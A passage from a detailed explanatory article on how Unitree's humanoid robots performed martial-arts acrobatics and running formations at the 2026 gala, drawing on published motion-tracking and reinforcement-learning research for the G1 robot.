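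Customers also saw rapid progress, from a lower starting point. Lei Yonglin, who began renting out robots in Changsha in February 2025, told China Daily (*Robots take center stage*, 2026) that one of his could "barely walk" when he bought it. Six months later it could run, and by early 2026 it performed more than a dozen routines. Lei says the improvement came from software updates, without costly new hardware. He has a business to promote, and the robot may not be a G1, since his fleet includes robots from both Unitree and its rival EngineAI. Still, his account suggests that the robots people could buy were well behind the ones in the companies' videos.

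The yangko dance didn't show everything Unitree's robots could do in January 2025. They could already run and do a backflip, so they did not go from shuffling to backflips in a year. The progress was still substantial. By the 2026 gala, the robots could do several flips without a pause and new moves such as the vaults and the airflare, and Unitree was confident enough to have a large group attempt them live. The largest gain was that Unitree could put on stage more of what it had filmed a single robot doing.

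## Judging balance and agility: how a robot learns a martial arts move

Unitree has not published the controller that its robots used at the 2026 gala. Several research groups have taught kicks, spins and cartwheels to the same model of robot, the G1, and published their controllers. Their papers explain how a robot can learn a martial arts move and what makes it difficult, but they don't describe the controller Unitree used on stage.

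Watching the act can't show whether Unitree's robots learned their moves by trial and error, since different methods can produce similar dancing. The humanoids that danced on soft carpet in Beijing in 2026 used no trial-and-error training for that dance. According to *Dynamic Whole-Body Dancing with Humanoid Robots*, their software used a physical model of the robot's body to plan the dance and correct the steps during the show. The best evidence that Unitree relied on learning is Wang's remark that his team ran hundreds of millions of simulated trials for one of the flips.

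The usual approach to acrobatics is motion tracking. Engineers pick a reference motion, usually a recording of a person, and train a controller to make the robot's whole body follow it without falling. They use reinforcement learning, which gives each attempt in simulation a numerical reward and adjusts the controller to increase that reward. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026) traces the idea to DeepMimic, a 2018 system for simulated characters.

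Physical humanoids took longer. In February 2025, *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used measurements from real G1s to correct the simulation. In June, *KungfuBot* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2025) taught the G1 kung fu from videos. In August, *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) taught harder moves without adjusting the method for each one. *BeyondMimic* is the best of the three to follow step by step.

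### Recording a movement and fitting it to the robot

Liao and colleagues took most of their movements from LAFAN1, a public collection of 40 motion-capture recordings, each several minutes long. They show people walking, dancing, fighting, falling and getting up again. Unitree had already adapted the recordings to the G1's body.

Video is easier to obtain but less accurate. Software has to estimate a three-dimensional body from flat pictures, so the resulting figure may float above the floor or lean at an impossible angle. Xie and colleagues therefore check whether the body's centre of mass stays close to its centre of pressure, the average point where the feet press on the floor. Their rule allows short unstable stretches, which any jump includes, provided the movement starts and ends in balance. The rule rejected four of the ten recordings in a test. The researchers trained controllers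 on those four anyway, and the best completed only 54% of its motion on average before failing.

The next step, retargeting, fits the movement to the robot. A G1 is shorter than an adult and has fewer joints, so software searches for joint angles that put its hands and feet in equivalent places without exceeding the joints' range. Copying a pose exactly can spoil the robot's contact with its surroundings. IEEE RAS's *Lujie Yang on Teaching Humanoid Robots by Preserving Interactions* describes OmniRetarget, a prize-winning 2026 method that preserves the relationship between the body, objects and terrain. This would matter more for the gala's table vaults than for a flip on open floor, because the robot can't push off the table if its hand passes five centimetres above it.

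Retargeting produces a list of positions and speeds for every moment of the move. The list doesn't include forces, so the controller has to learn those in training.

### Rewarding the controller for staying close

A typical controller is a neural network that runs about 50 times a second. Its inputs are the reference motion and the robot's proprioception (sensor data on its own joints, orientation and motion), and its output is a target angle for each joint. A simpler program then drives each motor towards its target as if a spring connected the two.

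The simulator runs thousands of copies of the robot at once. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman used 8,192 copies and 20,000 rounds of training, which took about 25 hours on one gaming graphics card. Based on their settings, that is 3.9 billion control steps, or about two and a half years of practice for a single robot.

The reward measures how closely the robot follows the reference. Liao and colleagues add up four terms:

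*r* = Σ exp(−error/σ²)

The terms cover position, rotation, linear velocity and angular velocity. In each, "error" is the squared difference from the reference, averaged over selected parts of the body, and σ sets how sharply error reduces the reward. A perfect match earns 1 per term, or 4 in total.

The table shows two cases, calculated with the σ values that Amadio and Mingo Hoffman used for the G1. The small errors are illustrative, and the large ones are ten times as big.

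| Term | σ | Small error | Reward | Large error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.3 m | 0.05 m | 0.97 | 0.5 m | 0.06 |
| Rotation | 0.4 rad | 0.1 rad (6°) | 0.94 | 1 rad (57°) | 0.002 |
| Linear velocity | 1 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.96 | 2 m/s | 0.02 |
| Angular velocity | 3.14 rad/s | 0.5 rad/s | 0.97 | 5 rad/s | 0.08 |
| **Total** | | | **3.85** | | **0.16** |

A robot that stays close to the reference earns nearly the full score at every step, while one that is far off earns almost nothing. BeyondMimic subtracts only three penalties from this sum: for nearing a joint's limits, for jerky commands, and for parts of the body hitting each other. No term is specific to kicks or cartwheels, so the same formula works for any move that has a reference.

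The formula gives the controller little useful guidance when the robot's error is very large or very small. When the robot is a metre out of place, moving five centimetres closer barely changes the reward. When it is already very close, getting closer also adds little if the tolerance, σ, is large. Xie and colleagues deal with this by starting with a large tolerance and tightening it automatically as the average error falls. In their simulations, no fixed tolerance was best for every move, but the automatic one was close to the best for all of them.

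### Drift, soft joints and difficult seconds

A robot that steps, slips and recovers gradually drifts from its planned position. Suppose it has drifted 30 centimetres to the left but is holding a perfect pose. If the reward compared every body part with its planned place on the floor, the position term would drop to 0.37, and the robot might lunge sideways to get back into place.

BeyondMimic avoids this by choosing an anchor body, usually the pelvis or torso, then moving the reference to the anchor's actual position and turning it to match the robot's heading. It keeps the planned height, so a robot can't earn the reward for a jump while standing on the floor. The controller can still receive the anchor's error and use it to return to the planned position. A good pose in slightly the wrong place is usually fine for a solo move but not in a formation of 24, where the robots also need an accurate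 estimate of where they are on stage.

The joints have to be fairly soft. Animators often make simulated joints very stiff, so that the limbs go almost exactly where the controller sends them. On a physical robot, stiff joints amplify sensor noise and absorb less of the shock of landing. Liao and colleagues set the stiffness *k* of each joint from its motor's inertia *I*:

*k* = *I*ω²

Here ω corresponds to a low natural frequency of 10 hertz. A soft joint sags under load, so the controller learns to produce enough force by aiming past the angle it needs.

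Amadio and Mingo Hoffman compared these settings with stiffer ones on a real G1. Average torque during a crouch was almost identical, but stiffer joints raised peak torque from 54.5 to 75.2 newton-metres and made the ankles wobble more afterwards. In simulation, stiffer joints did not clearly improve accuracy. The hardware comparison covers only one crouch, but it supports using soft joints for moves with hard landings, where a robot has little torque to spare.

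Long recordings raise another problem because most of their seconds are easy. If a three-minute dance contains one difficult second and training attempts start at random points, only about one attempt in 180 begins there. BeyondMimic divides the recording into one-second pieces and starts more attempts in those where the robot has been failing. It also gives extra weight to the seconds just before a failure, since a bad landing often results from a bad take-off. Some attempts still start elsewhere so that the controller can still perform the easy parts.

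The researchers tested the effect of concentrating training on difficult seconds by switching this feature off. Without it, the controller still could not complete three long recordings after 30,000 rounds of training. It failed at a cartwheel in one, a spinning jump in another and a balance in the third. With the feature on, the robot completed all three after 8,000 to 10,000 rounds. It also learned a short football celebration in 1,500 rounds instead of 3,000.

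### From simulation to the physical robot

A controller that works in simulation may fail on a real robot because simulated and real robots behave differently, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap. Sensors are noisy, motors respond imperfectly, and the model of the robot's body is never exact. Gao and colleagues single out the G1's ankles, whose motors act through a mechanical linkage that is hard to simulate.

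The standard remedy is domain randomization, which means varying the simulated physics so that the controller can't rely on one exact set of conditions. Liao and colleagues vary the floor's friction, the torso's centre of mass, and the zero position of each joint, the last to imitate imperfect calibration. They also disturb the robot during training. In a similar setup, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman vary the friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1.2, shift the centre of mass by up to 5 centimetres in some directions, and apply a push of up to half a metre per second every one to three seconds.

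Too much variation in training makes a robot overly cautious. A foot slips when its push tilts more than about 17 degrees from the vertical at a friction coefficient of 0.3, or 50 degrees at 1.2. A controller that can't tell how slippery the floor is has to stay near 17 degrees, and so gives up much of the sideways push that a grippy floor would allow. Gao and colleagues make the general point that randomization can have this effect. Liao and colleagues credit their success partly to randomizing only a few properties, along with accurate modelling and fast software. This is plausible, but they did not test the effect of each choice separately on the robot.

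ASAP goes further and measures the gap. Its procedure has four steps:

1. Train a controller in simulation.
2. Run it on a real G1 while a motion-capture system records what the robot does.
3. Replay the same commands in simulation, and train a second network to alter them until the simulated robot moves as the real one did.
4. Keep that correction in the simulator and train the controller again.

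If the simulated motors are too strong, a jump can work in simulation but fail on the robot. The correction weakens the commands to the simulated legs until the jump fails in simulation too, and the controller then has to learn to jump with less force. The final controller runs on the robot without the correction.

The researchers estimated that they would need more than 400 recorded clips to correct all 23 joints. But the motors overheated and two G1s broke while they were collecting the measurements, so the researchers used 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints.

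### What the G1 did in tests

BeyondMimic had the most impressive hardware results of the three. Liao and colleagues first tried 25 long recordings in a second simulator, and the robot completed all of them. The physical test area was too small to test everything, so they chose 29 demanding clips for the real G1. Some lasted only a few seconds, and one was a complete dance recording of about three minutes.

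The robot hopped on one leg, sprinted out and back, did two cartwheels in a row and turned 360 degrees during a forward jump. It could also repeat a football celebration from ASAP and a side kick from KungfuBot five times in a row. It sometimes had to catch itself during the single-leg balances, but it finished them.

The paper gives no success rate or number of attempts for the 29 clips. It reports occasional failures, which the researchers attribute to errors in the robot's estimate of its own position and speed. That estimate depends on assumptions about which parts of the body touch the floor, and those assumptions don't hold when a robot gets up from the ground. None of the moves the paper describes is a backflip.

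| | ASAP | KungfuBot | BeyondMimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2025 | June 2025 | August 2025 |
| Source of movements | Video | Mainly video | Mainly motion capture |
| Way across the sim-to-real gap | Randomization, then a correction learned from real robots | Randomization | A short list of randomizations |
| Hardest moves on the G1 | Jumps of more than a metre; a jump with a half turn | Jump kicks, spinning kicks, full spins | Two cartwheels in a row; a jump with a full turn |
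| Main limits | Needs motion capture and wears out robots | No sensing of surroundings; one controller per move | Errors in estimating position and speed |

Gao and colleagues found that their correction reduced the real robot's average position error from 61 to 50 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 for a single-leg balance. Liao and colleagues object that such corrections tend to fit only the motion they came from. The balance was not among the motions that supplied the data for the correction, so its improvement is evidence that corrections can carry over to other motions, though one example can't show how far.

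KungfuBot came closest to the gala's subject, with a real robot performing horse-stance punches and spinning roundhouse kicks, but its published hardware measurements come from ten trials of tai chi. The average position error, measured relative to the pelvis, was 37 millimetres on the robot and 33 in simulation. Tai chi is slow, which makes it an easy test of transfer from simulation to the robot. Even in simulation, the average error rose from 28 millimetres for easy moves to 125 for hard ones, so the close match in tai chi is weak evidence about the kicks.

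All three groups used the G1, so their results help separate software improvements from hardware ones. The best moves in these papers were single jumps in February 2025, and by August they included consecutive cartwheels. The teams chose different moves and may have had slightly different versions of the robot, so this is not a controlled experiment. But it is good evidence that training methods improved quickly between the two galas, without the stronger motors that Unitree later fitted.

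Newer work has improved on parts of all three. *HybridMimic* (Tay, Chang and Gu, 2026) added a physics calculation to the learned controller and reduced the error in the robot's overall position by 13% compared with BeyondMimic. The tests used a different humanoid, the Booster T1, and HybridMimic otherwise mostly matched the older method.

The larger change is that one controller can now follow many motions. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan et al., 2026) and *Humanoid Generative Pre-Training for Zero-Shot Motion Tracking* (Qi, Chen et al., 2026) scale up motion tracking, the second with two billion frames of movement. *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) reports a single controller that performs several extreme moves on real robots.

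### The single-leg backflip

Of the gala moves, the three backflips off one leg are the best test of balance and agility together.

At take-off, the leg has about a fifth of a second to push, and the push has to pass almost exactly through the robot's midline. With two feet on the floor, a robot can correct a sideways error by pushing harder with one leg. On one foot, it has to lean to put its weight over that foot and correct errors with its ankle, hip and free limbs.

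In the air, only gravity acts on the robot, apart from slight air resistance. The equations that Tay and colleagues use show why this matters:

*m***a** = *m***g** + Σ**F**

Here *m* is the robot's mass, **a** the acceleration of its centre of mass, **g** gravity and **F** the force from each foot. When the feet leave the floor, **F** is zero, so the robot cannot change its angular momentum or the path of its centre of mass. It therefore corrects a flip mainly by tucking or stretching.

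The next table gives rough estimates of how errors grow during an unaided half-metre flip, which lasts 0.64 seconds. All of them assume no correction in flight, and the sideways estimate treats the robot as a uniform rod.

| Error at take-off | Result at landing | What a viewer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 5% too little spin | 18° short of a full turn | Chest low, then a step forward |
| 5% too little upward speed | 18° short, and 0.03 s early | The same, slightly ahead of the other robots |
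| Push passes 1 cm to one side of the centre of mass | About 13° of sideways tilt | A sideways hop or a wide swing of the arms |
| 10 cm/s of unwanted sideways speed | 6 cm off the mark | A clean landing in the wrong place |

A slightly tighter tuck can make up for the missing 18 degrees, so a viewer may not notice it. Differences in timing are harder to hide. A 5% difference in take-off speed changes the landing time by only 0.03 seconds, about one frame of television, so viewers who saw some robots land before others in the gala's opening backflip were probably seeing larger differences in speed.

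On landing, a robot has to put its foot where it can catch the body, and its knee and hip have to bend without collapsing. A series of flips leaves no time for an extra hop like the H1's in 2024, so any error carries over into the next take-off. Suppose a robot is 4 centimetres out of balance after the first flip. If each later landing halves the error, it will be 1 centimetre after the third flip, but if each one increases it by half, it will be 9 centimetres. Three flips in a row are therefore better evidence of balance than three separate clips of one flip.

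Training a flip from beginning to end works badly, because the controller almost never reaches a good landing to learn from. Gao and colleagues found that in jumping tasks the controller may learn to stay on the ground, which avoids the penalty for a bad landing. They therefore start attempts at random points in the movement, including in mid-air with the right speed and spin, so that the controller can practise landing before it has learned to take off. They also stop an attempt when the robot strays too far from the reference movement, and tighten that limit from 1.5 metres to 0.3 during training. Under the initial limit, a robot could stay on the floor throughout a flip that rises half a metre, but the final limit would end the attempt.

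Unitree's own account of its training is short. Wang said that after the hundreds of millions of simulated trials, the team fine-tuned the move on physical robots. It isn't certain which flip he meant, because Geopolitechs merges two flips and CGTN (2026) places the remark directly after the launched flips. He added that the move made extreme demands on balance, response and landing stability, which would be true of either.

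Wang's total of 300 million is ordinary for this kind of work. If one attempt lasts two seconds, the training run by Amadio and Mingo Hoffman amounts to about 39 million attempts. At that rate, 300 million attempts would take one gaming graphics card about eight days. If Wang was instead counting control steps, his total would be fewer than the steps in a single such run. The amount of simulation therefore gives Unitree no obvious advantage over a university laboratory.

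The fine-tuning may be more important, but it's unclear what "fine-tuned" means here. The engineers may have adjusted joint settings by hand, altered the reference motion, or used measurements from the robots to correct the simulation, as ASAP does. KungfuBot and BeyondMimic transferred their controllers to the robot without further training, so tuning isn't always necessary. But the gala robots had stronger motors and new hands, and extra weight at the end of the arms changes how a robot spins. Unitree also had design data for its own motors and ankles and could repair a G1 that broke, whereas losing two robots was enough to limit a university team's experiment.

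## Judging the range of moves: one controller for a whole routine

The 2026 act used several dozen moves, and the robots had to go from one to the next without stopping. Engineers can build such a routine by switching between separate controllers or by training one controller to do everything. A single controller gives smoother transitions but is much harder to train. Unitree describes an approach between these two.

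### Why many moves are harder than one

A controller's neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, which training adjusts slightly after each attempt. Practising a backflip may raise a number that practising a slow turn then lowers. Wang and colleagues, who built the OmniXtreme controller, argue that these conflicts push the network towards cautious, average movements, which work for most recordings but fail on the fastest.

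Suppose a small hop and a backflip start from a similar crouch, but the hop needs 60 N·m from each knee and the flip needs 110. A controller that hasn't learned to treat them differently might use 85 for both. The hop then goes a little too high, which does no harm, but the flip ends well short of a full turn.

OmniXtreme measured the effect by training controllers on 10, 20 and about 50 extreme motions and testing each on the same ten. With ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy on those ten fell steadily as the training library grew, and beyond a certain size the robot began to fail outright. The test motions stayed the same, so the added motions caused the decline.

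Ordinary movement also crowds out difficult movement in training. In *Extreme-RGMT*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a general controller on about three hours of recordings. It succeeded at least 80% of the time on all but 17 minutes of the recordings, and those 17 minutes contained faster motion and more time in the air. In simulation, the controller completed more than 99% of ordinary motions but only 18% of a set of difficult ones, such as butterfly kicks and aerial cartwheels.

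Separate controllers avoid this interference but cause problems when the robot switches between them. A robot may finish a spinning kick leaning forward and still turning, a state that the next controller was never trained on. The safe solution is to return to a standard stance before each move, which the audience sees as a pause. Luo and colleagues describe this problem in earlier boxing robots, which moved unnaturally or even stopped when switching between expert models.

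An easier way to perform a whole routine with one controller is to treat the routine as a single long recording, as BeyondMimic did with a complete three-minute dance. Unitree could have joined its kung fu moves into one recording in the same way, so smooth transitions on stage are weak evidence of a general skill.

### Unitree's account of its own training

Unitree told Live Science that it had pre-trained a "stunt-motion model" on data from many stunts and then fine-tuned it. Pre-training teaches a network a wide range of movements, and fine-tuning trains it further on the few used in the show. A robot that can already control its body in the air has less to learn about each new flip, which would help explain how the team prepared dozens of moves in about three months.

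A second pre-trained model kept the robots on course for their target positions while they ran at high speed with a human-like gait. Unitree therefore had at least two models, and it hasn't explained whether it merged them or, if not, how a robot switched between them. CGTN also reports that the team fine-tuned "pre-trained general control models", in the plural, so that the robots could adjust their positions during martial arts moves.

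The robots needed separate training to handle weapons. A Unitree engineer told 陈, 杨 and 马 that each difficult move had its own technical barriers. With the staff, nunchaku and sword, the robot had to sense what the weapon was doing and adapt to outside forces. The company built physical models of the weapons and trained the robots with them in simulation. This makes sense for nunchaku in particular, because the free stick swings on a chain and pulls on the hand in a constantly changing direction, a force that is absent when a robot trains with empty hands.

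These accounts leave out how many movements Unitree used in pre-training, how much fine-tuning followed, and whether the company fine-tuned one model for all the stunts or a separate copy for each. Thirty copies of a pre-trained model, each tuned for one stunt, would fit the company's description as well as a single model that could do all thirty.

Even less is known about the software behind the 2025 dance. Live Science describes "clunky transitions between different routines", which switching between controllers tends to produce. But the choreography also included slow walks between figures, so the clunkiness may have had nothing to do with the controllers. CGTN contrasts the "pre-programmed 'puppets'" of the past with the autonomous machines of 2026, but doesn't describe either year's controller in any detail. The contrast is misleading because choreographers fixed the moves in advance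 in both years.

### How OmniXtreme combines many moves

OmniXtreme is the best public source on how Unitree thinks about this problem. Wang Xingxing co-wrote the paper, which comes from a laboratory that Unitree runs jointly with the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It appeared in February 2026, the month of the gala, but it reports laboratory tests, so we can't tell from it what ran on stage.

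The researchers first trained a specialist controller for each recording, using BeyondMimic's method. Their library combined the LAFAN1 recordings with about 60 extreme motions, including flips, handsprings, breakdancing, flying kicks and spinning sword slashes. Each specialist learns only one motion, so other motions don't interfere with its learning.

They then trained one larger network to copy all the specialists, a process known as distillation. During training, the network itself controls the simulated robot, and at every step the specialist for that motion supplies the command it would have given in the same situation. The network learns from these corrections how to recover from its own mistakes, which it would not learn from perfect performances alone.

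The copying uses a technique called flow matching, better known from image generators. The researchers mix the specialist's command with random noise and train the network to work out which way the noise lies. The training minimises this error:

‖*v* − (*ε* − *a*)‖²

Here *a* is the specialist's command, *ε* is the noise, and *v* is the network's estimate of the direction from *a* to *ε*. Suppose the right command for a joint is 0.2 and the noise is 1.0. An equal mix of the two is 0.6, and the correct direction is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Subtracting half of 0.8 from 0.6 gives 0.2, the specialist's command. On the robot, the network starts from pure noise and reaches a command in five such steps. The whole calculation takes about 10 milliseconds on the G1's own computer, fast enough for 50 commands a second.

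The table gives success rates in simulation for networks of similar size trained on the same data. The unseen motions are mostly walking, turning and simple dancing.

| Training method | Extreme motions | Unseen motions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on all motions at once | 79.5% | 85.3% |
| Specialists copied into an ordinary network | 89.2% | 86.0% |
| Specialists copied by flow matching | 95.2% | 89.2% |
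| Flow matching plus a correcting controller | 95.6% | 89.5% |

Learning from specialists accounts for about ten percentage points of the improvement on extreme motions, and flow matching for another six. The specialists also matter for judging the gala, because the team had to prepare every extreme move separately before combining them into one controller.

### Training with the limits of real motors

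The correcting controller in the last row adds little in simulation. It is meant to make the moves work on a physical robot. It is a small network that adjusts each command while the large network stays fixed. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning under harsher conditions, with stronger disturbances at the start of each attempt and steps of up to a centimetre in the floor. They also let the robot stray 1.5 times as far from the reference before ending an attempt, so that it could practise recovering.

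Most simulators limit a motor's torque to a fixed maximum, but a real motor produces less torque as it approaches its top speed. For the motor in the G1's knees, the researchers allow 111 N·m up to 14.5 radians per second, or 2.3 turns per second. The limit then falls in a straight line to zero at 22.7 radians per second. Halfway along that slope, at 18.6 radians per second, the motor can deliver only about 55 N·m, half of what a simulator with a fixed limit would allow. The difference matters most at the end of a take-off, when the knee straightens fastest. A robot trained with a fixed limit could learn a flip that its real legs are too weak to perform.

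Landing has the opposite problem, because the motors have to absorb energy. A joint's mechanical power is its torque multiplied by its turning speed:

*P* = *τω*

When the torque opposes the movement, the power is negative and the motor brakes, which can send current back into the robot's electronics. In the earlier example of a half-metre flip, each knee averaged about 65 N·m on landing if the knees did all the work. Sinking 30 centimetres bends each knee by about 120 degrees in a fifth of a second, or roughly 10.5 radians per second, so each one brakes at an average of 65 × 10.5 ≈ 680 watts.

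OmniXtreme's training penalises each knee for braking at more than 150 watts:

penalty = 10 × ((braking power − 150)/500)²

The penalty is 0.9 at 300 watts and 11.2 at 680 watts. Perfect tracking scores only 5 points per step, so training strongly favors landing more gently or letting the hips and ankles absorb some of the energy.

### What OmniXtreme did on a real robot

The researchers ran 157 trials of 24 extreme motions on a G1, all with the same controller. A trial counted as a success if nobody had to intervene and no safety system stopped the robot.

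| Type of move | Motions | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 7 | 53 of 55 | 96% |
| Martial arts | 3 | 28 of 30 | 93% |
| Handsprings | 5 | 31 of 35 | 89% |
| Breakdancing | 5 | 19 of 22 | 86% |
| Acrobatics | 4 | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| **Total** | **24** | **143 of 157** | **91%** |

These are strong results, and they include a count of failures, which Unitree's videos do not. But the categories are loose. The "flips" include a forward and a backward roll along the floor, which are much easier than a somersault, and the "handsprings" include a low crawl.

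The team also added the correcting controller's features one at a time, in a fixed order. Without any of them, flips and breakdancing were unstable on the robot and acrobatics failed consistently. Realistic motor limits were enough to stabilise the flips. Breakdancing also needed the stronger disturbances, probably because its many brief contacts with the floor leave little room for timing errors. The acrobatic moves kept tripping the robot's power protection until the team added the braking penalty. Because the team tried only one order and graded the results only as stable, unstable or failing, the test can't show how much each feature would help alone.

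Most of the remaining failures occurred in hard landings, when a motor drew too much current or the battery voltage dropped too low. The robot had usually kept its balance. This suggests that Unitree's new energy system for the gala mattered more than a viewer would guess.

A success rate of 91% would still be too low for a show. One robot performing ten such moves in a row would complete them all only 39% of the time, and a group of robots would do so even less often. For the gala, Unitree must have chosen more reliable moves, tuned them further, or both.

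OmniXtreme's library has a Webster flip and a backflip, but it lacks the gala act's table vault, wall flip and series of single-leg backflips. The controller receives the reference motion and the robot's proprioception, with no information about nearby objects, so it could only vault a table that stood exactly where the reference motion required.

### How far later controllers have gone

SONIC, from the chipmaker Nvidia, relies on scale. Luo and colleagues trained one controller by reinforcement learning on 611 hours of motion capture, using 128 graphics processors for a week. In simulation, they tested it on 7,016 clips of types of movement absent from training. A small version of the network, with 1.2 million adjustable numbers, failed on about 1 clip in 50, while the largest, with 42 million, failed on 1 in 250.

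On a real G1, SONIC completed 123 of 124 motions, with one attempt at each. The feet were the least accurate part of the body, which matters a great deal when a robot lands on one leg. Their average error was 54 millimetres, compared with 29 in simulation, while the upper body was almost as accurate as in simulation.

SONIC's training data contain more than 50,000 combat clips, including martial arts and sword fighting, but the two test sets that the team held back contain none, so the results don't show how well it handles new kung fu moves. The researchers also warn that the robot may lose its balance in very dynamic motions.

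FAST, introduced in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is closer to Unitree's description of pre-training followed by fine-tuning. It starts by training a general controller made of several small networks, plus another network that sets how much each contributes. When a reference motion looks badly off balance, the reward for following it exactly shrinks, so the controller learns to prioritize staying upright. In simulation, this and related techniques for improving balance raised the success rate from 84% to 98% on highly dynamic motions, and from 79% to 87% on similar motions from outside the training data.

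FAST adapts to new motions by freezing the general controller and training a small network that adds corrections to its commands. One constraint limits how much the small network reacts to slight changes in its inputs, and another keeps the combined commands close to the original ones. After adaptation to LAFAN1, the controller completed 90.6% of the new motions and 96.9% of the old ones. Without the two constraints, the rates were 86.2% and 94.7%. A real G1 did side kicks and single-leg squats without adaptation, but needed it for single-leg jumps and full-turn hops based on text prompts or video. FAST reports no success rates for its robot tests.

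Those differences are modest, but Extreme-RGMT reports a much larger loss in performance from careless fine-tuning. When Ma and colleagues simply continued training their general controller on difficult motions, its success rate on the hard AMASS set (drawn from a large public motion archive) rose from 18% to 55%, but the controller became considerably worse at ordinary movement.

To solve this, the researchers divide the simulated robots into two groups. Four fifths practise the difficult motions by reinforcement learning. The rest repeat motions the controller has already mastered, and training penalises the controller for any departure from its original commands. The researchers also reuse the most successful attempts at the hardest moments, because a robot that usually falls produces few good examples. The resulting controller completed 91% of the hard set and slightly more of the ordinary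 motions than before.

OmniXtreme completed only 36% of the same hard set, though it completed every motion tested from its own library. The two sets contain the same kinds of moves, but OmniXtreme's recordings had been cleaned up more carefully. The comparison favours Extreme-RGMT, which had trained on AMASS recordings, and judging by the percentages, the set probably had only about 11 motions. Even so, a controller that can do a Webster flip from one recording but not from a rougher one hasn't learned to do the flip in general.

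In one test, a person wearing a suit with motion sensors performed moves and a G1 copied them live, without a finished recording. The robot attempted a standing tucked flip, a running side flip, a twisting kick in the air and an aerial body twist five times each, and succeeded in 17 of the 20 attempts. Without the reuse of successful attempts, it succeeded in 9 of 20. The controller looks ten frames ahead at 50 frames a second, so the robot must run at least a fifth of a second behind the person.

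Ma and colleagues report that the controller can perform highly dynamic motions that were absent from its training data, but that it generalises poorly to movements with very different timing, coordination or contact with the ground. It can copy a new performance of a flip, but may need more training to perform a move unlike any it was trained on.

### A general skill or many prepared moves

The 2026 routine is better evidence that the team prepared many moves than that the robots have a general skill. Geopolitechs reports hundreds of millions of simulated trials for a single move, and the team also worked separately on the wall backflip and the weapons. A general controller may well have sped up all of this work, but the team still prepared the moves it meant to show.

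One controller quite possibly performed most of the floor acrobatics, since a laboratory that Unitree helps to run published a controller of this kind that month. That would be a real advance over using a separate controller for each trick. But a single network that can perform sixty rehearsed moves may not be able to perform a new one.

Testers can tell the difference by giving the robot a move it has never seen and allowing no further training. Unitree would have to freeze its software before outsiders chose the moves, and only first attempts should count. The moves should differ from the training data in more than speed or style and include flips and landings as well as kicks. If a robot succeeded at 20 out of 20 randomly chosen new moves, testers could be 95% confident that its success rate on moves of that kind was at least 86%.

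The live trials of Extreme-RGMT come closest to this, but the researchers chose the moves themselves. The robot attempted each of four moves five times, which is better evidence of how consistently it can repeat a flip than of how many different moves it could copy.

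## Judging group control: running formations and the claim of full autonomy

The robots already changed formation automatically in 2025. In 2026 they did so while running, and they kept their places through flips and spins. Unitree calls the 2026 performance "fully autonomous". That is probably true in the sense that nobody steered the robots during the act, but people had decided beforehand what the robots would do and when.

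### From walking to running

According to Zhao, the laser positioning used in 2025 was a form of SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). The software maps the robot's surroundings while working out where the robot is on that map. Unitree's prospectus lists lidar (which measures distances with laser light), cameras and motion sensors as typical sources of data.

In Cheng's English version of the interview, Wang said the slow walking between figures "didn't look good on stage", and that Unitree developed high-speed running specifically for the 2026 gala. Unitree's figure of 4 metres per second is roughly twice the speed it advertised for the G1 in 2024. On a stage, a robot can hold that speed only briefly. A robot walking at 1 metre per second takes 6 seconds to move 6 metres. If it runs, speeding up and braking at 4 metres per second squared, it takes 2.5 seconds and spends half a second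 at full speed.

Running also leaves much less room for error. The distance a robot needs to stop is

*d* = *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is its speed and *a* its braking rate. At the same braking rate, a robot needs about 12 centimetres to stop from the walk and 2 metres from the run. A robot at full speed therefore couldn't stop for a child who stepped out a metre in front of it, however good its sensors were. The safety of the act must have depended heavily on robots and children keeping to the routes they had rehearsed.

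Unitree Robotics claims the first "fully autonomous humanoid robot cluster martial arts performance (with quick cluster movement)". Like the company's other firsts, this one depends on its qualifiers, since without "martial arts" and "quick" the claim might also fit the yangko. The equipment list in 勃潺 includes version 3.0 of a group scheduling system, which suggests Unitree improved an existing system.

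### How small errors add up

Drift builds up over a long routine. If every move adds an error of size *e*, the typical error after *n* moves depends on whether the errors point in random directions or all in the same one:

random: *e*√*n*

same direction: *e* × *n*

If a robot is off by 5 centimetres on each of 30 moves, it ends up about 27 centimetres from its mark when the errors are in random directions and 1.5 metres away when they are all in the same direction. Real drift is likely to be a mixture, because slips vary while an uneven push-off or a badly calibrated ankle would send the robot the same way each time.

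Viewers notice the robot that is furthest out of place. If 24 robots each have a typical random error of 27 centimetres, the worst will usually be about 50 centimetres off.

The robot doesn't need to correct its position perfectly. If it removes only half of its error between moves, the error stops growing:

| Direction of the errors | After 30 moves, no correction | After 30 moves, half corrected each time |
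|---|---|---|
| Random | 27 cm | 6 cm |
| All the same | 1.5 m | 10 cm |

Wang described the same problem to 36Kr, saying that each robot drifts during intense moves and that Unitree developed positioning technology to bring the robots back to fixed places. To return to its place, a robot needs an accurate estimate of where it is, and its controller has to shift its position without spoiling the kick or spin in progress. Unitree says it fine-tuned its pre-trained controllers to make these mid-move corrections.

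### Keeping track of position through a flip

A robot can estimate its position from proprioception, the readings of sensors in its own body. While one foot is planted, the angles of the leg joints show how far the body has moved relative to that foot, and a gyroscope measures how far the body has turned. These measurements arrive very often, but their errors add up. Lidar measures the robot's position against walls and scenery, so its errors do not accumulate in the same way, but it can fail when the robot moves violently or something blocks the view.

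Unitree hasn't published the details of how it combines the two. The standard textbook method, the Kalman filter, predicts the position from proprioception and then moves that prediction part of the way towards the lidar measurement:

*x* = *x*ₚ + *K*(*x*ₗ − *x*ₚ)

*K* = σₚ²/(σₚ² + σₗ²)

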